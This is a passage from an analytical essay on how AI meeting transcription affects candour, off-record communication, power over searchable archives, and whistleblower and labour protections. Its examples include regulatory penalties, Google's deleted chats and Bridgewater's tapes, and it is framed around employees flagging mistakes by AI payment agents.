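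The data can't show this, because they include no unrecorded meetings for comparison. Read AI itself warns that "correlation isn't causation", and that companies that adopt such tools may already run more considerate meetings. Stoller was less cautious in the press, writing that recorded meetings "lead" junior staff to speak nearly as much as managers.

Another result in the same data fits the theory badly. In hybrid meetings, people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as those who joined remotely. Read AI attributes this to people in the room feeling less observed. But the software captured those meetings too, so recording alone evidently does not even out the conversation. Visible reminders on a screen might, though nobody has tested that here. Speaking time is also a poor measure of candour. A junior accountant could talk for as long as her manager without mentioning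 that she thinks an agent is paying the wrong supplier.

Fellow, another notetaker company, asked about candour more directly in a survey. *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* (Wood, 2025) reports that 84 per cent of respondents change what they say when an AI notetaker is present. Most respondents (72 per cent) worked in IT or operations, and the article gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question. Fellow advertises its privacy controls, so it benefits if customers worry about recording.

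Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show what people change. Some may leave out criticism, which would hurt an audit, while others may repeat a decision slowly so that the software records it, which would help. The respondents had reason to be careful, since 47 per cent of active users had known a notetaker to record or share something they hadn't meant it to capture.

The AutoMeet trial surveyed only 42 engineers, but their answers were more informative. When Baeuerle and colleagues asked an open question about the drawbacks of recording, twelve answers mentioned personal or confidential data. In four answers, engineers said that recording inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas, and in another four they objected that it makes a permanent record of statements the speaker never meant to be final. These numbers are small, but the engineers had to think of the objections themselves,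 so others may have agreed without writing it down. Most of the engineers accepted recording, but they were considering a fairly harmless system that deleted its recordings and left names out of its summaries. They might have worried more about an archive that keeps every sentence with the speaker's name.

In *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings*, an article for managers of professional associations, Harrison and Macchiarella (2026) predict that recording will make junior people speak less in strongly hierarchical cultures, and that people working in a second language will rely more on prepared statements. Both predictions are plausible and resemble what happened at the Fed. However, the article mentions "some qualitative studies" of a chilling effect without naming any, so it is informed opinion at best.

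#### The missing experiment

No published trial seems to have randomly chosen which workplace meetings to record, but a company could run one using much the same method as *Nudging Attention to Workplace Meeting Goals* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2026). That randomised experiment covered 361 employees of a technology company and 7,196 of their meetings. It tested whether a short survey before a meeting makes people think more about the meeting's purpose, and used another survey afterwards to collect the results.

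The hard part would be finding out what people said, or didn't say, in the unrecorded meetings. Researchers could ask everyone anonymously afterwards whether they had kept a doubt to themselves. They could also put a known mistake into the material for each meeting, such as a payment an agent sent to the wrong account, and have a participant note whether anyone raised it. Unlike speaking time or a general question about behaviour, this would measure the kind of speech that matters for overseeing agents.

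### When the listener is a machine

Some evidence suggests instead that people may be franker with an AI system than with a colleague. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), participants tried a virtual co-host that privately asked them how a meeting was going. They said they answered honestly, and the researchers suggest that an AI agent may cause less discomfort than a human host when collecting criticism. However, people may overstate their own honesty. The participants also chose to answer a specific question, which is very different from having software transcribe everything they say.

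A much larger study could test this properly, but it has no results yet. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes a randomised trial with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. The Strategic Management Society accepted the proposal for its October 2026 conference. One group would have no organised way to raise problems, another would have surveys and a human coach, and a third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The researchers would track everyone's performance for three to six months.

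One prediction is that the AI agent may produce more usable suggestions but make people feel less heard, because its attention doesn't signal respect as a manager's does. Some consultants may also see it as surveillance. If these predictions are right, a company would learn more from its staff but make them less willing to keep talking.

The trial would count each person's suggestions and separate ideas for improvement from concerns about harm, the distinction that matters for warnings. Written comments could become much more common, since only about 19 per cent of the firm's current team surveys contain any. But because the trial would compare ways of asking people for their views, it would not show how they behave when their ordinary meetings are transcribed and archived.

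### Which warnings about agents are most at risk

After 1993, the Fed's members kept presenting data and prepared arguments, and newer members presented more of both. They gave up questions and quick exchanges, and probably some open disagreement with the person in charge. The AutoMeet engineers say recording may also discourage people from sharing half-formed ideas.

Recording could encourage some warnings about an agent and discourage others. An accountant who has found three duplicate payments can list them in a report, and recording gives her an extra reason to present it, because the transcript will prove that she warned everybody. A clerk who has only noticed that the agent "seems a bit odd this week" has nothing to put in a report. She would probably raise it as a question, and she would look foolish in the transcript if the behaviour turned out to have an innocent explanation. Early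 warnings are likely to sound like the clerk's, since staff usually notice strange behaviour before they have access to a log that could confirm it.

Doubting an agent comes close to disagreeing with a senior colleague if that colleague chose it, set its permissions or promised the board that it would save money. Software may otherwise be easier to criticise than a person, who could take offence. Because disagreeing with a senior colleague is risky even without retaliation, tentative doubts from junior staff seem the most likely to go unspoken, though no study has tested this for warnings about agents.

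Losing employees' warnings could be harmful, because organisations act on many of them. Tamme and Levin cite a study of 555 occasions on which employees raised ideas or problems. Reports of problems tended to get a more urgent response, and organisations acted on 83 per cent of the urgent cases, compared with an average of 71 per cent.

An auditor should also give less weight to silence in a recorded meeting. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody in an unrecorded meeting had doubts about an agent, and a 60 per cent chance that such a person would mention them. If nobody objects, the chance that somebody had doubts falls to 29 per cent, by the same calculation as for an empty search.

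If recording reduced the mention of doubts by the same 29 per cent as questions at the Fed, people would raise them about 42 per cent of the time, and the result would be:

(0.5 × 0.58) / (0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5) ≈ 37 per cent

The difference is modest, and it assumes a perfect transcript and a perfect search. But recording would still have made silence less informative, even though the silence would have seemed better documented. An auditor who needs to know whether people trusted an agent should ask them privately as well as search the transcripts.

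Managers can also change what people expect to say in a meeting. At the Fed, reasoned argument increased with the arrival of a new chairman, not with publication, and newer members contributed most in the round where everyone had to present something. A company could borrow that format by asking each person at a regular meeting to report anything strange an agent had done since the last one. The clerk could then mention her vague doubt when her turn came, without needing the courage to interrupt.

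## Where conversation moves when people avoid the record

The clerk could also mention her doubt in an off-record channel, which is any conversation, app or meeting that the archive does not capture, such as a corridor chat or a private text message. People who worry about a transcript can say less, or they can say the same things off the record. A search of the archive finds nothing in either case.

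The second possibility is worse for an auditor. If the clerk keeps quiet, her doubt can't influence anyone else. If she texts the finance manager on Sunday and the manager tells her to let the payment go ahead, they have made a decision that isn't in the archive. Monday's transcript may then show a short discussion in which the manager confirms the payment and nobody objects. Even if every word is accurate, the auditor will misunderstand what happened, because the transcript looks complete and has no obvious gap like the one a failed recording leaves.

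No study seems to have measured how much talk moves off the record once a company starts transcribing its meetings. The best-documented cases involve written messages at banks and at Google.

### Bankers on their own phones

American financial firms must keep many of their business messages for regulators to inspect. In December 2021 the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures and other derivatives, began penalising firms whose staff did business by personal text message or on apps such as WhatsApp. SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year. One action can cover several companies in a group, so the number of firms is harder to give. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the two agencies' combined total at nearly $3.6 billion. The last large round, announced in the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million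 Combined* (2025), included Blackstone, Charles Schwab and KKR.

JPMorgan was the first, paying $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the bank admitted that the practice was firm-wide and that staff did not hide it internally. Managing directors and other supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules also texted about business. The bank acknowledged that investigators had permanently lost access to some evidence. The CFTC (2022) found that senior staff at other firms had used unapproved apps for years.

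Bank of America is the most useful case for an auditor, because some of the missing messages concerned permission to trade. *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.*, a September 2022 CFTC order, describes a managing director who ran a trading desk and routinely told his traders to delete messages. In March 2021, when the bank already knew that the CFTC was investigating the desk's trades, he moved the group to the encrypted app Signal and set its messages to delete after one day. After CFTC staff asked in May to speak to him, he turned the deletion off and began telling traders to use approved channels, but the group still exchanged about 250 messages before closing the chat in August. In some of them, traders sought his sign-off or advice before making particular trades.

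The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings about the desk head, though it admitted that employees at all levels had used unapproved apps. Anyone auditing the trades from the bank's archive would have missed the sign-offs. Staff had routinely deleted messages, so the bank didn't know how much was missing and couldn't confirm that it had fully answered earlier subpoenas.

Under new leadership, the SEC argues that its 95 actions identified no direct harm to investors and misused its resources. ICI, a trade body for investment funds, calls the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, said in March that the agency would no longer prioritise cases about off-channel messages alone (Nicodemus, 2026). But the rules still apply, as Choe and Patrone explain in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications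 Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, fined a firm $750,000 under them in January.

The critics are probably right that most bankers texted because it was convenient, but an auditor misses the message whatever the reason. The lack of identified harm is also weak reassurance, because some of the missing messages were evidence that investigators had asked for.

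### Google's disappearing chats

From 2008, Google deleted its employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. Edelman (2025), in *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, describes a memo from that year in which Kent Walker, a senior Google lawyer, warned staff against writing down frank ideas that could be "used against" the company in court. Google kept the setting even after receiving notice to preserve evidence.

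Google also taught employees to add a lawyer to emails about sensitive matters and to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Adding a lawyer was meant to make the emails privileged. Lawyer-client privilege lets a client keep confidential requests for legal advice out of evidence, but an ordinary business email doesn't qualify just because a lawyer received a copy. Google's outside lawyers first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then had to produce them when a review found they weren't.

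Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* summarises a letter from companies suing Google. The letter quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitting that he too had marked emails as privileged merely to indicate that they were confidential.

Three federal judges criticised these practices in separate antitrust cases:

| Case | Judge's view | Consequence |
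|---|---|---|
| App store (Epic v. Google), James Donato | Google wilfully failed to preserve relevant business chats | The jury could assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google |
| Search, Amit Mehta, August 2024 | Google went to startling lengths to avoid a paper trail | No sanction, because he could find Google liable without one |
| Advertising technology, Leonie Brinkema, April 2025 | Google's "systemic disregard" of evidence rules and misuse of privilege may deserve sanctions | No sanction, for the same reason |

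The federal court for the Northern District of California (2024) made its finding in the Epic case after a hearing with witnesses. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports Brinkema's decision. Mehta warned that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one".

Google lost all three cases even though its staff avoided the record. But Mehta thought the training had worked, and found it no wonder that the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages seen in earlier antitrust trials. An auditor searching Google's messages for "dominance" would have missed documents, like the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, but in this case because Google had trained its staff to avoid the word. The government could still win because it had other evidence from years of litigation, which an auditor looking into one agent's payment won't have.

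### Why lawyers want the notetaker off

Even a company with nothing to hide has a legal reason to keep meetings off the record, because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the transcripts. beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026), an extract from a New York Times article, points out that transcripts preserve jokes, offhand comments and statements that the speaker quickly corrected. A person writing minutes would leave these out, and many of the meetings would otherwise have no record. Choe and Patrone mention a complaint that the SEC's approach to text messages had "effectively turned every hallway conversation into a record", which comprehensive transcription does almost literally.

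A transcript can also weaken privilege, which a client may lose by sharing legal advice with outsiders. In *A senior comms exec says your AI notetaker could be your company's* (Angelo, 2026), Arielle Patrick, who advises companies on strategy, says she has often seen clients lose privilege after a notetaker sent confidential notes to a group that included no lawyer, though she gives no details. Copying in a lawyer wouldn't necessarily have protected privilege, as Google's emails show, but software that distributes notes automatically can easily send legal advice to people who shouldn't have it.

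Lawyers also have to worry about a February 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers using Claude. ABC News reports that the judge did so because the defendant had already shared the material with a third party, the AI service.

One trial judge made that ruling, so other courts don't have to follow it. It concerned documents that a defendant had made with a chatbot, not a lawyer's advice in a meeting that software was transcribing. It also doesn't settle whether a company keeps its privilege when it uses a transcription service whose contract requires confidentiality. Companies already store privileged emails with outside providers, and courts don't generally treat that alone as giving up the privilege. A company could reasonably argue that using a transcription service on similar terms should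 be treated the same way.

Until more courts have ruled, cautious lawyers will probably advise turning the notetaker off whenever legal advice comes up. ABC News suggests letting it run for most of a meeting and stopping it before the delicate topics at the end. This is sensible for the participants, but the transcript will lack whatever they considered most delicate. Unless the transcript shows that the meeting continued, a later reader may assume it ended there.

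Haber predicts that staff will game exemptions for sensitive meetings, which he imagines being labelled something like "AC Priv". This looks sound given what happened to the privilege label at Google. Exempt meetings would be even harder to check than Google's emails, because reviewers could read the emails afterwards and reject the claim of privilege, while an unrecorded meeting leaves them nothing to read. If the finance manager discussed the $48,000 payment in a meeting that was exempt because a lawyer joined for five minutes, an auditor would have only the participants' word that they needed legal advice.

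### How uneven recording distorts the archive

Suppose managers approve 1,000 agent actions in a year, and 100 of them are risky. The archive captures 95 per cent of the routine approvals but only 40 per cent of the risky ones, because people prefer to discuss awkward decisions elsewhere. It therefore contains 855 routine approvals and 40 risky ones:

risky share of the archive = 40 / (855 + 40) ≈ 4.5 per cent

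The true share is 10 per cent. The company could truthfully report that it records nearly nine in ten approvals, while an auditor relying on the archive would think managers take risks less than half as often as they do.

Recording more routine talk doesn't help:

| Routine approvals recorded | Risky approvals recorded | Share of all approvals recorded | Risky share of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
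| 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 94.0% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 8.6% |

If the company records the remaining 45 routine approvals, its coverage rises to 94 per cent, but the archive understates the share of risky approvals slightly more. An archive that recorded 40 per cent of each kind would be less than half the size and show the right share. The bias depends on the ratio between the recording rates for routine and risky approvals, so only recording more of the risky ones can both reduce the bias and give the auditor the missing evidence.

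The rates in this example are invented. If people mostly leave the record for convenience, as many of the bankers probably did, routine and risky talk could disappear at similar rates. The Bank of America case suggests that risky talk disappears faster, since the desk's head told traders to delete messages more often in the months when regulators were looking at their trades. One desk can't establish a general pattern, but people are probably less willing to record decisions they might have to defend than decisions they are proud of.

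If the archive holds 40 risky approvals and an auditor knows that these are only 40 per cent of the total, she can calculate that there were 100. She still would not know what people said in the other 60 conversations, which may differ from the recorded ones because managers have the most reason to hide their worst decisions. She would also find fewer than 40 in the archive, because of errors in transcription and search, which compound as in the earlier chain calculation.

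The agent log can help her estimate the recording rate. If it lists all 1,000 actions, she can search the archive for an approval of each one and find none for 60 of the risky actions. She then at least knows which actions to ask about. Without a separate list of the agents' actions, she couldn't tell that anything was missing.

### When avoiding the record leaves evidence

In some of the finance cases, off-record channels left traces, and using one itself counted against somebody. A defender of comprehensive transcription could cite these cases, but both things happened under conditions that many offices won't meet.

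The CFTC learned about the messages at JPMorgan and Bank of America from third parties. In JPMorgan's case, another party's communications revealed the traders' texts, some of which the bank should already have produced under subpoena (CFTC, 2021). Messages can come to light this way when someone outside the group has a copy and is willing, or obliged, to hand it over. The desk head at Bank of America evidently saw the risk, because he asked two outside brokers to delete their messages with him, and at least one did. If the finance manager and the clerk use disappearing messages or talk in the corridor, there may be no copy for an outsider to hand over.

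Moving off the record can also show what a person knew. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, a brokerage's representatives had texted about business although they knew the firm banned it. Choe and Patrone report that in February 2026 the judge inferred from this that they knew the firm wouldn't keep the messages. At that early stage of the case, the inference was enough for the SEC to continue with its charge that they had helped the firm break the record-keeping rules. But the judge dismissed the theory that two of them had committed fraud by using texts to hide their conduct. An auditor should be similarly careful, because a private chat may show that people wanted to avoid the archive, but it doesn't show what they discussed or prove that the decision was wrong.

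Moving a conversation off the record is stronger evidence of wrongdoing when innocent people rarely do it. When Bank of America analysed the personal phones of thirty employees, the vast majority had broken the messaging policy. If nearly everyone texts about work, whether or not they have something to hide, a text is almost no evidence of wrongdoing. Setting messages to vanish while regulators are investigating your trades is far stronger evidence, because innocent people are much less likely to do it.

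The inference is also fairer when staff have a clear rule they can realistically follow. Two SEC commissioners objected in 2024 that financial firms seemed to have no "achievable path to compliance". A company that required every work conversation to be on the record would have the same problem, because almost everyone would break the rule. A better rule would require managers to approve large agent payments, and record any later changes, in the payment system. Few people would have an innocent reason to do either by private message, so an exception would deserve an explanation.

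Any suspicion should fall on the person who chose the channel. The jury in the Epic case could hold the missing chats against Google because Google controlled the setting that deleted them. If the finance manager insisted on discussing the payment by phone, the missing record is a reason to doubt her account but not the clerk's.

People can discuss a payment wherever they like, but to change what an agent does, someone has to type an instruction, alter a setting or click a button. A good log will capture that step, which gives auditors evidence that investigators of purely human decisions may lack. The log won't capture a decision to leave the agent alone, though. If an accountant mentions duplicate payments over lunch and her manager tells her to drop it, nobody gives the agent a new instruction. The log shows nothing unusual, and the archive contains no sign that anyone warned the manager.

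## Who can search the archive and what that does to power

If the accountant had raised the duplicate payments in a recorded meeting instead of over lunch, the archive would hold both her warning and her manager's reply. An auditor could use that exchange to hold the manager responsible. The manager could also search everything else the accountant had said that year for a reason to dismiss her. Which is more likely depends on who may search the archive and what the law lets them do with the results.

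### The argument that power moves upward

Critics of workplace recording worry that it strengthens the people at the top of a company. Their argument has three premises:

1. Search makes it cheap to inspect what people said in the past.
2. Permission to search follows rank, so managers can search their staff's conversations.
3. Staff can't search their managers' conversations in return.

If all three hold, managers learn a lot about their staff while staff learn nothing new about their managers, and control moves upward.

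The first premise is the strongest. Employees spend 11.3 hours a week in meetings, according to statistics quoted by the business technology site Verdict. That comes to about 542 hours over 48 working weeks, so a manager would have to listen full-time for more than thirteen weeks to hear a year of one person's meetings, while searching the transcripts takes seconds.

Errors in transcription and search protect staff less than one might expect. An auditor who needs the accountant's one objection has to find that particular passage, which had about a 50 per cent chance of getting through every step in the earlier illustration. A manager who wants a pretext can use any awkward remark. If the accountant made ten of them in a year, each with the same independent chance, the probability that he finds at least one is:

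1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9 per cent

False alarms hardly matter to someone fishing through the archive for anything he can use, because he can stop at the first useful result. A mediocre archive therefore serves him much better than it serves an auditor.

Some critics add that cost, not law, used to prevent this kind of inspection. That is roughly right for much of the United States, where federal law and most states let one participant consent to a recording on behalf of everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains. California and some other states are stricter. The claim is wrong for Germany, where recording a private conversation without permission is a crime. The law can also discourage recording without forbidding it. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, writes that his lawyers called him crazy when he began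 taping meetings, because the tapes could become evidence against the firm.

The second premise depends on the company's settings. Otter's chief executive, Sam Liang, told Verdict that Otter opens nearly all its meetings to all staff, apart from some personnel and confidential ones. But only half of his own meetings are open to the wider business. Otter's software also lets a customer keep every meeting with a particular person private. A chief executive has more confidential business than most people, but staff can still read a smaller share of what he says than of what they say to each other.

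Executives would have a much smaller advantage if people could search only the meetings they had attended. By Verdict's figures, senior executives spend about half their working week in meetings, or about 20 hours of a 40-hour week, so they could search less than twice as much talk as the average employee. The large advantage comes from permission to search meetings they did not attend, which chief executives were asking Granola for.

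### Bridgewater's tapes

Bridgewater is the best test of the third premise, because it let staff listen to their bosses. Long before AI notetakers existed, the firm recorded most of its meetings and kept them in its Transparency Library. In Talks at Google (2018), Dalio says that the firm taped all meetings for everybody to hear. Other accounts include more exceptions. Business Insider's *Like 'reality television'*, based on interviews with several former employees, describes recorders that people chose to switch on. Shen's *Read the World Largest Hedge Fund's Response to Claims of Harassment* (2016) includes the firm's own explanation, and Dalio describes the limits in *Keep exceptions to radical transparency very rare*.

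| Material | Who could hear it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most meetings | All employees | Shen |
| Talk about an absent colleague | Whoever spoke was supposed to send that colleague the recording | Business Insider |
| Very sensitive material, after a leak to the press | Nearly a hundred trusted people at once, others after a delay | Dalio |
| Health matters, security details, timing of major trades | Kept confidential | Dalio |
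| Personal complaints | A confidential team outside the management chain | Shen |

The rule about absent colleagues is a protection that few companies offer. If the finance manager blamed the accountant in a meeting, the accountant would hear it. But the firm had about 1,700 employees at the time of the Business Insider article, so a hundred trusted people would have been roughly 6 per cent of the staff. The people at the top could decide which recordings were too sensitive for everyone else.

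Dalio believes the tapes made wrongdoing harder and helped resolve claims faster, and points out that the firm went decades without a material legal judgment against it. Bridgewater told Shen that in an anonymous survey employees gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 to the statement that its culture was key to its success. But employees can believe this and still be afraid to criticise the boss. In its 2023 statement Bridgewater also said that a third of its staff had been there for at least ten years, which is some evidence of satisfaction, though those who hated being taped had presumably left.

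Former staff have described something much harsher. In 2016, The New York Times drew on complaints to two public agencies and interviews with seven former employees to describe a workplace of constant surveillance. It reported that the firm showed new hires a video of a manager in tears after Dalio and others confronted her. Fortune (2023) summarises a similar account from the journalist Rob Copeland's book *The Fund*, in which Dalio sent such a video to all employees.

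Copeland's book also contains the clearest alleged case of a recording used against a critic. A senior executive complained about Dalio to a colleague after a meeting, apparently forgetting that the recorder was still running. A junior employee transcribed the tape and sent it to Dalio, who ordered an investigation of the executive. According to the book, Dalio then let only about a tenth of the staff learn the full story. It also describes how a group of about two dozen employees chosen by Dalio listened to recordings and rated their colleagues.

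Dalio calls the book fiction and says Copeland bears a grudge because Bridgewater once rejected his job application. *Ray Dalio slams 'tragedy' of a New York Times journalist's shocking book* (Daniel, 2023) reports that Copeland disclosed the application in the book, printed the firm's comments throughout and stands by his account. Neither Dalio nor the firm had announced plans to sue, but that is weak evidence that the book is accurate, since American law makes it hard for a public figure to win a libel case. The book's individual scenes deserve caution. Its general picture is more credible because Dalio himself describes restricting access after a leak, although he may have meant a different episode.

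Confidentiality clauses make it hard to know how typical the critics are. In June 2016 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, challenged such clauses in Bridgewater's contracts (Buchalter Nemer, 2016). The agency withdrew the complaint in October without a ruling, and Pullman & Comley's *The NLRB's Challenge To Bridgewater's Confidentiality Clauses* infers that the firm probably agreed to loosen them. Former employees with good or bad memories of the firm may have kept quiet because they feared a lawsuit.

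Giving everyone access to the tapes evidently doesn't give them equal power. The firm gave more weight to the opinions of people it rated as "believable", and Dalio's rating was among the highest. Financial Advisor reports that the company said other highly rated employees could overrule him, while some former employees said everyone had to do things his way. A junior analyst who heard Dalio make a mistake on tape could complain about it, but Dalio could end the analyst's career. The concentration argument can therefore hold without its third premise, as long as managers decide what happens to people after a search.

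A new chief executive has since abolished the cards on which Bridgewater employees rated each other, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report in Financial Advisor. The report also describes a court petition by two dismissed long-time employees, who allege that the firm fired them partly for criticising its performance. Bridgewater accused them of seeking a large payout and asked to move the dispute to arbitration. An outside law firm had found no merit in one man's internal complaint, and he says Bridgewater refused to show him the law firm's report. In 2026 Bridgewater still described its culture as anchored in "radical truth and transparency", but that doesn't establish whether it still tapes its meetings.

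### What fifty employees worried about

Bridgewater told job candidates about the tapes, so people who disliked the idea could stay away. Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, interviewed a less self-selected group: 50 American, Chinese and German employees, whom they asked about software that analyses and evaluates recorded meetings. They identified five tensions:

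- control of the data by employees or by management
- privacy or transparency
- less or more psychological safety, meaning people's sense that they can speak up without punishment
- use of the data for learning or for evaluation
- trust in AI or in people

The third of these is the most surprising, because it means employees could imagine recording making them safer. A person whose boss shouts at her may welcome a record of it. The fourth suggests that this feeling would disappear if transcripts were used to evaluate employees. The accountant might like a transcript that helps her recall what the supplier said, but be much less happy to see it in her annual review.

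The researchers use these tensions to derive four ways of managing such tools, which they call surveillance, benevolent control, meritocratic and social contract. They favour the last because it encourages the fullest discussion of how to use the tools and could give employees more control and a greater sense of safety. That seems sensible, but they did not test it. Fifty interviews are good for discovering what people worry about, but they can't establish how common each worry is or whether power shifts once a company starts recording.

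### When the record helps the weaker side

The best reply to the concentration argument is that people with little power already lose disputes that come down to one person's word against another's. If a junior employee suggests a better way to check the agent's payments and her manager later presents it as his own, a dated transcript can show who said it first, provided the speaker labels are right.

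A transcript can also preserve evidence of discrimination. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whose employer dismissed her in a video meeting in February 2025. The notetaker Fireflies kept recording her colleagues' conversation after she left the call, then sent her the transcript, in which one colleague hoped her replacement would be a "strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The court has not yet decided whether she was dismissed because of her sex, but without the transcript she would probably never have learned of the remark.

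Waninger learned what her colleagues had said about her because automatic sharing was on by default and nobody had thought about the setting. Clifford Chance sensibly advises companies to turn it off, which protects their confidential discussions. But at a company that does so, the next person in Waninger's position will have to sue to see what her colleagues said about her.

A lawsuit does open the archive to the other side, which worries company lawyers but helps an employee. But she first needs money, a lawyer and a plausible claim, and arbitration often allows a much narrower search for evidence than a court does. Employees can also make their own recordings. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) describes portable devices that work without the company's network or permission. In states that require everyone's consent to be recorded, the accountant could break the law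 by using one secretly.

The archive's most valuable use in overseeing agents would be against executives. Suppose the managing director told an agent's operator to "just get them paid" and later blames the clerk whose account was used to make the payment. The transcript could clear the clerk, but only if the company recorded the managing director's meetings as fully as the clerk's, he can't remove the passage, and someone who doesn't report to him may search for it. If his meetings are exempt, a larger archive makes the clerk's position worse, because it contains every careless thing she said about the payment but none of what he said.

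### What happens to people who warn about an agent

If the accountant reports duplicate payments in a recorded meeting and her manager fires her a week later, the timing is useful evidence of retaliation. But if she goes to a regulator or a journalist instead, the same archive can help the company identify her as the source.

Suppose a newspaper article mentions three facts about the agent, and the company discussed each in a different meeting, with 20, 15 and 12 people present. A search might show that only two people attended all three meetings. One of them could be the source, but the source could also be someone who heard about the meetings later or read the transcripts, in which case the company will suspect two innocent people. The company should log searches of the archive to catch managers who snoop, but the log would also record the accountant's search for evidence of duplicate payments.

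No published case seems to involve anyone searching a transcript archive for a person who had warned about an AI agent. The closest precedents involve other records. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had secretly monitored the computers of five of its own scientists. The scientists had warned that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices, and the agency suspected them of leaking confidential information. The software captured messages they had sent to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The agency had to choose its targets and install the software first, whereas a company with a transcript archive would already have months of an employee's conversations by the time it suspected her.

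American law protects some of these people. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules, even if they report it only to a supervisor. Paying an invoice twice by mistake usually isn't fraud, so the accountant who reports an agent for it might not qualify. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover mistakes in a payments department.

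An archive can also weaken the protection of someone who does qualify. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The company can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company with two years of her conversations has far more material for that defence. A judge should ask whether the company found its other reasons before or after her report, which the dates of its searches would help to show.

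The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further. It requires companies to keep the reporter's identity confidential, and if she shows that she made a report and was later harmed, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The directive also allows a spoken report to be recorded only with the reporter's consent, so a company that transcribes everything by default would have to exclude those conversations unless the reporter agrees. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it applies only to listed areas of EU law, and many of an agent's mistakes break only the company's own rules.

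### What workers can refuse or demand

In the United States, employees have few rights against being recorded by their employer but somewhat stronger rights against being spied on while they organise. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees act together to improve their pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board has long treated spying on this activity, or giving the impression of spying on it, as unlawful interference. These protections do not extend to supervisors and managers.

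For an archive, this probably means that a company may record ordinary meetings for business reasons but takes a serious legal risk if it searches the recordings for talk of a union. Two clerks who complain together that the agent's mistakes are causing them unpaid overtime would have a good claim to protection. The accountant who says on her own that the agent is paying the wrong supplier would have a weaker one, because she is worried about the company's money, not working conditions. In a 2022 memo, the NLRB's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, proposed a stricter test for employers whose electronic monitoring would tend to deter organising. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, before the board had adopted the test.

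German employees can bargain over workplace recording if they have elected a works council. The council has a right of co-determination over technical systems intended to monitor behaviour or performance, and the courts include any system capable of such monitoring. This clearly covers an archive searchable by speaker. Management can't introduce the archive until the council agrees or a conciliation board decides, which gives staff bargaining power over who may search it and for what purpose. Works councils in many other European countries have only a right to information and consultation.

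The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to every workplace in the Union. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because an employee who depends on her boss for her salary isn't free to say no. They need another legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. They must also tell staff why they are collecting the data, and can't freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A company that introduces transcription to save people from taking minutes would have trouble justifying searching the transcripts for disloyal remarks.

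The GDPR also gives the accountant limited access to the archive by letting her request a copy of her personal data, which would normally include her own words and what colleagues said about her. The company may remove passages to protect other people, so she is unlikely to get the managing director's half of the conversation in full. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data, which could include an employee's request for evidence to use in a dispute.

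Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. A plain transcription tool wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one intended to evaluate staff from their transcripts would. As of December 2026 the duty isn't yet in force for such systems, because it was delayed until December 2027 along with the Act's logging duties. Even then, it won't give workers a right to refuse the system. Workers already have stronger protection in one respect, because employers have been banned since February 2025 from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

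### The vendor's copy

Access extends beyond managers and staff. In most companies the transcripts sit on the notetaker vendor's servers, and some vendors use customers' conversations to improve their products. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes the allegation that Granola does this by default on certain plans, with anonymised data, unless the customer opts out. A participant without an account can't opt out. Opting out later may not help much either. Barnes & Thornburg note that, according to Granola's own policy, nobody can extract data from a model after training.

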